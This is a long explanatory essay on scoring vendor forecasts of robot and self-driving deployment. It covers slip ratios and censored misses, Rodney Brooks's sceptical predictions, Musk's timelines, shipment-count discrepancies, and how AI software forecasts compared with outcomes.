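# How reliable are vendor forecasts of robot cost and deployment timelines?

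## What robot makers forecast and how a forecast can be scored

A vendor forecast is a dated statement about price, volume or capability by a company selling the product or one of its executives. Companies that build robots and self-driving vehicles issue many of them in press releases, earnings calls, stock-market filings and social media posts. The machines range from robotic arms, which factories have bought in large numbers for decades, to humanoid robots, which are roughly human in shape and whose annual sales first passed ten thousand in 2025. People estimating how soon machines will take over physical work tend to rely on these forecasts because there is hardly any better data. Most robot sales are between businesses, and private companies see little reason to publish figures on them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University therefore told the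 US Commerce Department that estimates of robot demand are "inherently speculative".

### Four things vendors forecast

A single announcement often mixes different kinds of forecasts. One kind is about when a machine will be able to do some job. For example, Benzinga reported Elon Musk's promise that Tesla would have "genuinely useful" humanoid robots in low production.

Other forecasts concern unit price. Musk has said Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, will be priced at about $30,000 if production passes a million a year. He did not make clear whether that million includes Tesla's self-driving Cybercab. Such a price forecast depends on a volume forecast, so nobody can show it is wrong until production reaches that volume.

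The third thing vendors forecast is production volume. When Agility Robotics (2023), which makes a two-legged robot called Digit, announced its RoboFab factory in Salem, Oregon, it expected capacity for hundreds of robots in the first year and the ability to grow past 10,000 a year. The last thing they forecast is the number of robots doing paid work. The warehouse operator GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids into warehouses over four years if trials succeed (*GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, Robotics & Automation News, 2026).

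### From capacity to useful work

Capacity is what a production line is designed to make, output is what it does make, and delivery is what reaches outside customers. Useful deployment is a further step, in which robots do work that somebody would otherwise pay a person to do. At Agility these quantities differ widely. Its RoboFab plant has a design capacity of 10,000 robots a year, but Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated for the research institute Epoch AI that it makes roughly 150 to 500. Even that range is hard to reconcile with the number of robots customers have. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), which draws on Agility's filings and investor slides, lists fewer than ten robots at each customer, including three at GXO, and about ten units built of the newest model, Digit 5. Perhaps the Epoch range describes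 what the line could make at present. Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362, none of it from robot sales. GXO's Digits have done useful work, moving more than 100,000 totes (plastic bins) since 2024, but GXO's chief executive says the company has yet to earn a return on its humanoids.

The same gaps appear across the industry. The Chinese maker Unitree (2026) reported that in 2025 it made more than 6,500 humanoids and delivered more than 5,500, and that orders were higher than deliveries. Quoting its orders would therefore make the company look larger than quoting its deliveries. In *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, Owens (2026) reported in October that Tesla had started making Optimus and could begin shipping to customers in 2027, so Tesla had output but no deliveries.

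The largest gap is between delivering robots and having them do useful work. Wang (2026), writing for the research firm Interact Analysis in *Humanoid Robot Production Surged Tenfold in 2025, But Commercial Deployments Remain Limited*, estimated that more than 20,000 humanoid robots were produced worldwide in 2025. About 10 percent went into real-world applications, mostly small pilots, while the vast majority went to research, data collection and entertainment. The Shenzhen company UBTech said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to *UBTech*, a comment from MERICS, a German institute that studies China. At that rate, a thousand robots would replace at most five hundred people working the same hours.

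### Price, manufacturing cost and system cost

The price is what a buyer pays for the robot. The manufacturing cost is what the maker spends to build it, and a maker trying to win customers quickly may sell below that. The system cost is the robot's price plus the cost of everything else needed to make it work on site, including grippers, safety equipment, integration and programming. A fall in manufacturing cost may not lower the price, since the maker can keep the difference, and a fall in price may barely reduce the system cost.

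Agility's Digit shows how much the choice matters. Sacra, a research site for investors, gives a price of around $150,000 including integration support. Agility also rents out its robots, and Nexithon Technologies describes an illustrative investor model in which one robot brings in about $500,000 over five years. Agility's largest order, 1,000 robots for a little over $300 million on a three-year contract, fits that model at roughly $100,000 per robot per year. The rental fee includes maintenance and software, and the order is for the newer Digit 5, so the purchase price and the rental fee don't contradict each other. Comparing Musk's $30,000 with either figure means comparing a bare machine at a future scale with a package on sale now.

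### Who makes the forecasts

Manufacturers are the obvious source of forecasts, but they are far from the only interested parties, meaning anyone who benefits when others believe a forecast. Vendors' investors and trade bodies also qualify, as do rivals and sceptics with products of their own. Rivals matter more than one might expect. The Chinese maker Agibot claimed the lead for 2025 with more than 5,100 humanoids and used a count by the research firm Omdia to put Unitree at 4,200, whereas Unitree's own figure was 5,500 (Caixin Global, 2026).

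Investors and banks produce the largest forecasts. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) cites a Citigroup forecast of a $7 trillion market by 2050, and CSET cites one of $5 trillion from Morgan Stanley. Banks can also guess too low. Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley had raised its forecast for China in 2026 from 28,000 units to 50,000. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) carried one count that put the world total above 38,000 by the end of September. Chinese makers dominate that total, so the earlier forecast looks too low.

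Consultancies and market-research firms sell advice to the industry they describe. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* calls humanoids a "trillion-dollar market" and asks which companies will position themselves early enough. Counterpoint Research, whose shipment counts journalists quote widely, advises manufacturers. Trade bodies such as the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) publish figures they collect from the industry. CSET argues that the IFR and financial analysts have outsized influence on the debate because so few others have data.

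Independent researchers have the least to sell, but their estimates often start from vendor numbers. To work out how much factory floor a humanoid needs, Denain and Rivière assumed that Agility's target of 10,000 robots a year was "slightly overstated" and used 60 percent of it. The size of the discount was also an assumption.

### Slip, slip ratio and open miss

Slip is the time between the promised date and the date when the company met the promise. The slip ratio is the time actually taken divided by the time promised, both counted from the day of the forecast. If a company announces a product for release in two years and delivers it after five, the slip is 5 − 2 = 3 years and the slip ratio is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5. Unlike the slip, the ratio accounts for the length of the forecast. A fifteen-year forecast that is also three years late has a ratio of only 18 ÷ 15 = 1.2, which is decent.

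Tesla's Model 3 is a real example from car making. Musk aimed to build 5,000 of the cars a week by December 2017, and Tesla reached that rate in the summer of 2018 (Fortune, 2026). If "summer" means the end of June, the slip was six months. The ratio of actual to forecast time depends on when he made the forecast. If he made it at the start of 2017, he allowed twelve months and Tesla took eighteen, a ratio of 1.5. If he made it at the start of July, he allowed six months and Tesla took twelve, a ratio of 2. A scorer who doesn't know the date of the forecast can report the slip but should not report the ratio.

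An open miss is a promise that is still unmet after its due date, so its final slip is unknown. In 2011 the electronics manufacturer Foxconn announced that it would have 1 million robots in its factories by 2014, but according to CSET it had 40,000 by 2016. (Foxconn planned to use these robots rather than sell them, so this is not strictly a vendor forecast, but it can be scored the same way.) Scored in 2016, the slip was at least two years and the slip ratio at least 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7. Promises about volume should also be scored by the ratio of promised to actual volume, which here was 1,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 25, because slip alone doesn't distinguish a company one robot short of its target from one 960,000 short.

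### Which promises go into the score

Leaving out open misses until the outcome is known makes vendors' forecasts look more accurate than they were. A hypothetical example has five promises, all made ten years ago and due two years later.

| Promise | Time taken | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 years | 1.0 |
| B | 3 years | 1.5 |
| C | 4 years | 2.0 |
| D | unmet after 10 years | at least 5.0 |
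| E | unmet after 10 years | at least 5.0 |

The three promises that came true have an average ratio of 1.5. Including D and E at their lowest possible values raises the average to 2.9, and it will keep rising each year that they stay open. The median of all five is 2.0 whatever happens to D and E, because both are already above it. Statisticians call records like D and E censored, and medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

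Scoring only kept promises is most misleading for recent forecasts. Any 2024 promise that vendors have already kept was kept quickly, so a sample of kept promises from the past few years will make the industry look punctual even if it is not.

Restated dates cause a related problem. Suppose a company says every January for five years that its robot will arrive within twelve months, and the robot arrives at the end of the fifth year. The five forecasts have slip ratios of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, but a scorer who looks only at the latest one would see a perfect forecast. Each forecast needs to be scored from the date it was made, and the first needs to stay in the record. Restating dates is common enough that the headline of Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026) ends with the word "again".

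The opposite error is to collect only famous failures. Reporters write about the million robots that were never deployed but rarely about targets that companies met. If a company makes twenty forecasts, meets fourteen roughly on time and misses six badly, a list drawn from news stories about broken promises will include only the six and give a miss rate of 100 percent instead of 30. Vendors sometimes beat their own forecasts or raise them. UBTech raised its 2026 shipment guidance for its Walker S robots from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000, according to Counterpoint Research. The remedy is to choose which forecasts to include before looking at outcomes, for instance every dated forecast by a given set of companies over a given period. Forecasters call such a set of similar past cases a reference class.

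### Words that spoil the score

This arithmetic works only if the scorer can tell whether the promise came true, and much vendor language makes that hard. "Up to 1,000 robots" is consistent with any number from zero upward. The "capability to scale" to 10,000 a year has no date, so no delay can be measured. On earnings calls, companies add a legal warning that results may differ materially from what executives predict, as Tesla did on the call that Fortune (2025) transcribed. The warning covers every forecast on the call, so a listener can't use it to identify which ones the speaker doubts.

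Agility Robotics said it had deployed Digit at nine customer sites, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). Nexithon Technologies describes nine "committed" facilities and only one deployment that a customer has confirmed with a count of work done. Agility aims for up to 25 sites by the end of 2027, and its success will depend heavily on whether the scorer counts committed or deployed sites.

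Forecasts of the "AI robotics market" are even harder to score. Analysts value that market at $20 billion to $23 billion in 2025, but CSET points out that the phrase can cover anything from the wheeled robots in Amazon's warehouses to the welding arms in car plants. Even for humanoids alone, Interesting Engineering reports eight forecasts of the 2035 market that range from about $9 billion to $251 billion. Estimates of the current market are also doubtful. The research firm MarketsandMarkets puts the humanoid market at $2.92 billion in 2025, or about $146,000 per robot even on the high count of 20,000 machines. Yet Unitree, with more than a quarter of those machines, had total revenue of 1.70 billion yuan (about $240 million) that year, according to prospectus figures in China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). That is at most about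 $44,000 per humanoid, even if the company's robot dogs had earned nothing. Either the market figure includes a good deal besides robots or it is wrong, and any forecast based on it has the same problem.

Four counts of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) gives nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC. Part of the spread may come from what counts as a humanoid, since IDC includes robots on wheels and Unitree leaves them out of its own total. The sources also differ on how the robots are used. Counterpoint Research assigns more than 60 percent of shipments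 to entertainment, data production and research, while TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports another breakdown with more than 70 percent in "industrial and commercial" use. Both could be true if the second counts entertainment, such as dancing at a shop opening, as commercial use. Whether a vendor or bank forecast of 24,000 shipments for that half-year was right would depend on which count was used.

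"Autonomous" is the most troublesome term because so many capability forecasts depend on it. The international standard definition of a robot requires only "a degree of autonomy", and the IFR, which uses that definition, excludes autonomous cars from its robot statistics. At the 2026 Beijing half marathon for humanoids, 38 percent of the teams used fully autonomous navigation, according to IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), but navigation is much easier to automate than handling objects. Wang expects most humanoids in the near term to be semi-autonomous, with people controlling some tasks remotely. Some machines that their makers call autonomous also rely on remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere help or instruct the machine. Whether a robotaxi with such support counts as driverless is disputed.

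A forecast's score can depend heavily on how its terms are defined. Suppose a company promises an autonomous warehouse robot in two years. After two years the robot works, but a remote operator steps in on one task in five. After six years it works alone. The slip ratio (actual time divided by forecast time) is 1 if "autonomous" allows remote help, but 3 if it doesn't, which makes the robot four years late. It is fairest to define success on the day of the forecast and keep that definition, even if the vendor later adopts an easier one.

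### The competing answers

People handle vendor forecasts in four main ways. Some would ignore the timelines altogether, reasoning that a company has an incentive to promise an early date whether or not the product is close. Others expect the machine to arrive, but later than promised. A third group sets the promises aside and uses Wright's law to project cost from the number of units produced. A fourth group starts with the vendor's forecast and corrects it by the size of the errors in similar past forecasts.

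## The view that vendor timelines should be ignored

The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the best-known case for ignoring vendors' dates. He used to direct MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and later Robust.AI, which builds warehouse robots. In *Deployment at scale takes decades* (2025), he advises readers to "just laugh" when people with a barely working lab demo promise to change the world in two years.

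In *The Rodney Brooks Rules for Predicting a Technology's Commercial Success*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2018, Brooks proposed judging a technology by what people have already done with it. If nobody has shown it working in a lab, it is a long way off, and if only prototypes exist, it is still distant. If companies have deployed versions at scale and the remaining improvements are gradual, it may arrive fairly soon. This method considers what companies have done but doesn't use their forecast dates.

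### Four speeds

Brooks explained his reasoning in August 2026 in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He thinks a new technology involves four processes that run at very different speeds.

| Process | How long it takes | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a research idea into a solid lab demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes far longer | Artificial neurons: first models in 1943, breakthrough in image recognition in 2012 |
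| Generating hype | About a year | "AI agents": on no San Francisco bus ads in mid-2025, on nearly all the AI ads a year later |
| Deploying a finished product at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux: begun in 1991, adopted by Microsoft in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | Over 50 years of deployment at scale | Domestic electricity, shipping containers |

In his view, forecasters go wrong by assuming that factories and homes will change as fast as lab research. Once a method works in the lab, a rush of work often brings major improvements every six months or so. But deployment depends on supply chains, customer support and customers' willingness to change how they work, and better lab results do little for any of these.

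Brooks's main hardware example is self-driving cars. In 1987 he attended a talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich. In 2012 he rode in a forerunner of the cars that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now runs. By 2026 Waymo had permission to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars.

One reader asked whether these cycles are getting shorter. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made in every one of his examples. Past technologies are a sensible starting point, but his reply is weak because he chose the examples, and a list of slow technologies doesn't rule out fast ones.

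### What a demonstration video is worth

Vendors often support their timelines with videos. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*, Brooks objects that viewers don't know how many takes the company needed or how well the robot handles slightly different conditions. Some videos are sped up, and others show a robot that a person is controlling remotely. In a lab, graduate students help the robot through its task, but a customer's robot has to work without them.

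Brooks's rule of thumb is that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after the lab demonstration to succeed 99.9 percent of the time, and that each further decade adds another nine. A robot that handles 1,000 items a day would fail about once a day after the first decade and once every ten days after the second. He bases the rule on almost five decades in the field, not on a dataset. Waymo roughly fits it, since about twelve years passed between his 2012 ride and a San Francisco service that felt driverless to him as a passenger.

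The problem is worse for humanoids because vendors sell them as general-purpose machines. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that robot hands can do one task well on video and still fail at most others. He also thinks companies are training humanoids on the wrong data, because videos of people's hands don't record force or touch. The newsletter Understanding AI makes a similar point about Unitree's dancing robots. The robots weren't remotely controlled, but their dancing is a poor guide to whether they can pack boxes, which requires handling objects.

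Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, disagrees. He told Fernholz, in *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, that general-purpose robots can be valuable without human-level dexterity. He sells such robots, but he has a point, because a machine that only moves plastic bins could still pay for itself. The argument from videos is sound but limited. A company would publish an impressive video whether its robot was one year from useful work or ten, so the video is little help in choosing between those dates and is no evidence for the later one.

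### Delays from outside

Brooks also claims that outside events usually delay new technologies, although a bad enough event, such as a war, can speed them up. His example of a delay is the rocket company Blue Origin, which announced in late 2025 that it would expand its short tourist flights to the edge of space. NASA's new administrator then let the company compete to land astronauts on the Moon, and at the end of January 2026 it paused the tourist flights for two years.

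The claim is plausible because a product launch needs many things to go right at once, and most surprises will disrupt one of them. If the claim is true, vendors' dates would be too early on average even if every vendor were honest, because plans rarely include events that nobody has thought of. Still, a handful of cases is too few to show how often outside events cause delay.

### Eight years of dated predictions

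Brooks has tested his own forecasts in public, which few sceptics do. *My Dated Predictions*, published on 1 January 2018, put dates on developments in self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and he promised to review them every year until 2050. His label NET 2028 means "no earlier than" 2028, BY 2028 means that the development will have happened by then, and NIML means "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

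In July 2026, he settled seven more predictions before their dates arrived, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. One was that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026, so it would have needed five times as many in 2027. Another was that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of US car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5 percent. He also counted as correct his prediction that no robot would deliver packages from a van to inside the front door before 2028.

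The taxi prediction is closer than he expected but will probably hold. By 2 September 2026, Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It had added nine of them in the previous eight months. To reach 50 by the end of 2027, it would need to add 36 more in sixteen months, twice that pace.

Vendors did much worse. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks lists twenty forecasts that major executives made about self-driving cars in 2017. None of the eighteen that had come due had proved correct. These were prominent promises from a year of great excitement, so they may overstate how unreliable the average vendor is.

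Brooks's own errors were mostly optimistic. He judges that he was a little too optimistic overall, though many readers in 2018 thought he was very pessimistic. When SpaceX said it would land cargo on Mars by 2022, Brooks doubled the time and predicted a landing no earlier than 2026. He now thinks it is many years away. He had also hoped for a lab demonstration of the package-delivery robot by now, and nobody has produced one. The Mars case suggests that doubling a vendor's timeline may not be enough to correct it.

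### The trouble with "no earlier than"

Brooks marks a NET ("no earlier than") date as correct if the thing did not happen before that year, even if it never happens. A forecaster who wrote NET 2100 beside every item in 2018 would have a perfect record today. If a capable home robot goes on sale in 2045, NET 2030 and NET 2044 would both be correct, but only the second would have been much use to someone planning a care home.

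The seven predictions from July show how much the format matters. Six were NET dates, and Brooks counted all six as correct. The only BY date, for weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, failed. (He introduces it as a success and then concedes that he was too optimistic.)

Brooks also made some riskier and more useful predictions, which would be wrong if the event came either too early or too late. In 2018, the official schedule had astronauts reaching orbit on a new American rocket that year. Brooks predicted it would happen no earlier than 2019 and by 2021, and SpaceX did it in 2020. He expected a second company to follow by 2022, but Boeing took until 2024.

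When a vendor had promised an earlier date than Brooks's "no earlier than" (NET) prediction, a correct NET prediction means the vendor was wrong, and Brooks was repeatedly right about this. That supports his distrust of vendor timelines, but it doesn't provide a date to use instead.

### When the definition moves

In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He did not count his prediction as simply wrong, because Waymo's cars can get help from remote staff and the service doesn't always drop people where they want. He calls such verdicts "hemming and hawing" and gives them when a product looks like what companies promised but isn't.

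Some readers call this bending the rules. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a Hacker News thread, one commenter complained that the standard was so "broad and ambiguous" that probably nothing Waymo did could meet it. Another suggested registering the predictions on a third-party forecasting platform. The home-robot prediction raises the same problem. Its 2018 wording required only a robot that could get around almost any US home, but when Brooks scored it, he excluded small four-legged robots, partly because they are unsafe around children.

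The importance of remote help depends partly on how much of it there is. Waymo (2026) reported that in February it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride. A taxi driver works for the whole ride, so Waymo has eliminated most of the driver's labor. The figure leaves out the gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open, and Waymo has an interest in reporting a low number. Senator Markey's office (2026) found "a stunning lack of transparency" about remote staff across the industry, which supports Brooks's complaint that companies hide them.

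Remote staff can also be a bottleneck. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo cars sent so many confirmation requests at dark traffic lights that a backlog formed and cars blocked intersections. Brooks is right that relying on remote staff isn't what people meant by "driverless" in 2018, but his scoring is inconsistent. In July he agreed to count services with remote help for the 50-city prediction, which survived. The 2032 prediction failed under the same rule.

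His newer predictions are vaguer. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks looked ahead to January 2036:

- The successful quantum computers will simulate physical systems directly.
- Only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the US.
- Robot hands that companies can actually deploy will remain "pathetic" next to human hands, and walking humanoids will stay unsafe near people unless engineers invent new mechanisms.
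- Researchers will find promising alternatives to today's artificial neurons but no clear winner.
- The language models that matter will be ones that can explain their sources, with other software keeping them in check.

Brooks's prediction about humanoids could hold even if they become a large business. He says that deployed dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic, so a vendor could sell 100,000 robots to move boxes without refuting him.

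### The sceptic's own products

Brooks is an interested party too. His company, Robust.AI, sells Carter, a wheeled robot that works alongside people in warehouses, and competes with humanoid makers for investors. In his essay on dexterity, he says that venture capitalists he pitched to asked why anyone would build wheeled robots when humanoids would take over most human jobs in two years. The slides for a 2025 talk, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, repeat his warning about demonstration videos and also present Carter. In the July review, he writes that Waymo has remote helpers, while his own robots have none and "just work". Robust.AI also reposts his predictions on its website.

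One of Brooks's earlier companies, Rethink Robotics, sold thousands of factory robots with a head, torso and arms, which he counts as humanoids. Industry observers cited by Fernholz say the company never gained much traction. Brooks may know better than anyone why such robots are hard to sell, or he may be too quick to assume that others will fail as he did.

Brooks's commercial stake doesn't explain all of his forecasts. He made his self-driving predictions in 2018, a year before he co-founded Robust.AI, and he had no rival car to sell. His views on humanoids therefore deserve more skepticism than his views on self-driving taxis.

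### What a sceptic would have missed

Sceptics can claim to have been proved right too early. The Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described them as "ultimately validated" when authorities ordered driverless taxis off the streets. The company most affected was Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, which closed, while Waymo kept expanding. The article also quoted Brooks's warning that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner". Two years later Brooks was writing about massive investment and peak hype. He had said only that a winter "may" be coming, but anyone who acted on the warning would have prepared for the wrong thing.

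Brooks himself acknowledges a larger miss, the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. It had launched 46 times by the start of 2018 and a total of 582 times eight years later. Falcon 9 was already flying and landing reliably in 2018, so his rule from that year would have allowed for guarded optimism. About half the launches carried SpaceX's own payloads, mainly Starlink satellites, so the company created much of the demand for its rocket.

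Waymo is the clearest case against ignoring vendors altogether. In January 2026 it had promised five more cities for the year, by Brooks's account. Brooks thought it had a good shot at this target because of its "track record of meeting their promises", and it had opened nine by early September. Someone who disregarded its plans would have greatly underestimated its expansion.

In the same January scorecard, he gave Blue Origin similar credit, writing that it was careful with its projections and likely to come close to what it promised. He expected its tourist flights to increase sharply in 2026, but within the month the company paused them for two years.

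## The view that vendors are late but right

Waymo usually meets its forecasts, so they are easy to defend. Some people also defend companies that miss theirs. They concede that car and robot makers run late, but they expect the promised machine to arrive eventually and think that ignoring it because of a bad date is the bigger mistake. Teslarati, a news site for Tesla enthusiasts, quotes the writer Trent Eady as saying that if Musk promises the moon in six months and delivers it in three years, "you've got the moon." The slip ratio in that example is 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6.

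### What vendors know

The best reason to listen to a vendor that is often late is that it has information nobody else has. Its engineers know why prototypes fail, and its managers know what suppliers charge and which customers have signed. Outsiders have to infer this, mostly from what the company publishes. If a vendor knows all this and still spends its own money on a machine, that is some evidence that the machine is possible.

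Inside knowledge seems to help less with forecasting dates, at least for manufacturing. Tesla's production delays in 2017 came partly from battery modules, which Musk said "should be the thing we are best at" (Zipkin, 2018, *Elon Musk Admits He Was Wrong, But His Confidence Is Still Intact*). Two months later he conceded that Tesla had automated its factory too much (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’*). Tesla overestimated what robots would do in its own factory, which it knew as well as anyone could.

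### Dates as targets

Some of these dates may never have been meant as best guesses. The investor Gene Munster thinks Musk has to announce ambitious dates because suppliers, investors and employees all hear them, and any group that "senses wiggle room" will slow down. In CleanTechnica's *Gene Munster* (2019), he adds three to nine months to Musk's targets to get a realistic date.

Musk gives a different explanation. At Tesla's June 2018 shareholder meeting, an investor asked whether to keep discounting dates for "Elon time". Musk said that he did "have an issue with time", that he names the date when he thinks something can happen, and that he would probably add "some sandbag" in future (Fortune, 2018). NDTV quotes him calling himself "a naturally optimistic person". Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, which covers an earlier Musk biography, argues that he picks the date that would hold if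 everything went as well as physics allows, and then more or less believes it.

Whether Musk is being tactical or sincere, his date is near the early end of the plausible range. If a launch depends on five independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. With ten such steps, it is about 11 percent.

Ambitious targets do sometimes seem to speed up work. After SpaceX's third rocket launch failed in 2008, Musk gave the company six weeks to get another rocket ready, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Goal Timelines Tend To Miss The Mark*. The fourth reached orbit about eight weeks after the failure. But Tom Mueller, who designed SpaceX's early engines, says in Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* that people try harder to meet a schedule they might just achieve, while a physically impossible one demoralizes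 them. He calls setting such schedules Musk's "biggest weakness". These stories also all come from a company that survived, and founders whose deadlines drove their engineers away rarely get biographies. A private target would also motivate staff. Only Munster's point about suppliers and investors requires a public date, and companies want to impress investors most of all.

Munster's rule works for the Model 3, which reached its production target about six months late, but it fails for the Cybertruck. In 2020 Musk said production would start in 2021, and in 2021 he said 2022, according to Business Insider. Deliveries began on 30 November 2023. Against the first forecast, the slip was 23 months and the slip ratio was between 2 and 3, depending on when in 2020 he spoke. Both figures are a little high because production started a few months before deliveries. Musk also gave an "aspirational"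 date of 2022 for launching people to Mars, and later 2024, but this still hasn't happened. Isaacson told PBS (2023) that Musk is good at "turning the impossible into the just very late" and guessed that colonizing Mars would take about 20 years, so no fixed number of months can correct the dates for both a car and a Mars colony.

### The record of AI software forecasts

Supporters of this view have better evidence from AI software than from cars. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts by researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). He included his own, from a March 2025 essay and from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey he joined that August. Almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than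 it did. Superforecasters and the public underestimated its progress the most, and experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly the only ones who were too optimistic, "and only a little". By his account, someone who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 339 experts and found that most rejected the lab leaders' forecasts of human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The panel raised its expectations of AI's impact in spring 2026 but was still too slow on at least one question. The median expert predicted that by the end of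 the year AI would be able to complete software tasks 3.4 hours long with 80 percent reliability. The evaluator METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

Epoch AI scored forecasts from a separate survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The median forecasts for the end of 2025 were accurate or fairly close on four of five AI benchmarks, but they greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

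| Forecaster | Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | Score on FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
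| Epoch AI's 421 respondents | Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| Epoch AI's 421 respondents | Score on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% |

This is strong evidence against ignoring AI companies, but weaker evidence that their dates are right. A six-month forecast that takes six to 18 months has a slip ratio between 1 and 3, which is no better than Tesla's record with the Model 3. An extra year hardly matters on a six-month forecast. But a product forecast to take five years would take six if the error is a fixed year, and could take fifteen if the error grows with the length of the forecast. Eighteen months of data can't show which is true, and the leaders' boldest forecasts had not come due when Todd scored them.

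The verdict also depends on how forecasts are scored. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks each prominent prediction as a hit or a miss by its deadline, and only one of the five settled so far was a hit. One miss was the March 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably read this as a claim about Anthropic's code alone, and still concluded that it probably had not come true seven months later. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so Amodei was right about the direction but too early. These five predictions are weak evidence about company leaders in general, because the site chose them for their prominence and one of them, about radiologists, came from the scientist Geoffrey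 Hinton.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by independent forecasters, was more aggressive than most forecasts. Two of the forecasters, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that its measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. At those rates, a milestone predicted for a year ahead would take 16 to 18 months.

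Sceptics of AI made larger errors. In November 2024, the commentator Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Its revenue rose from $165 billion that year to $201 billion in 2025, as Luu found in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*

### From code to machines

Todd's result is about software. When an AI model works, its maker can offer it to millions of people within days if it has enough computers. A robot maker has to buy parts, build every unit, prove to each customer that the machine is safe around staff, and send someone to repair it when it breaks. Each of these steps can delay deployment. AI companies depend on hardware too, but they rent it from an industry that already makes chips and data centers in bulk, while humanoid makers are still building their supply chain.

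A 2022 forecasting tournament offers a rough test of whether people misjudge software and physical equipment in the same way. Experts had given probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent to the scores that language models went on to reach on three benchmarks, and superforecasters had given 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups were too pessimistic about AI but too optimistic about climate technology, much of which is equipment that somebody has to build and install. This is only one tournament, but it suggests that people who underestimated AI software may not be underestimating robots.

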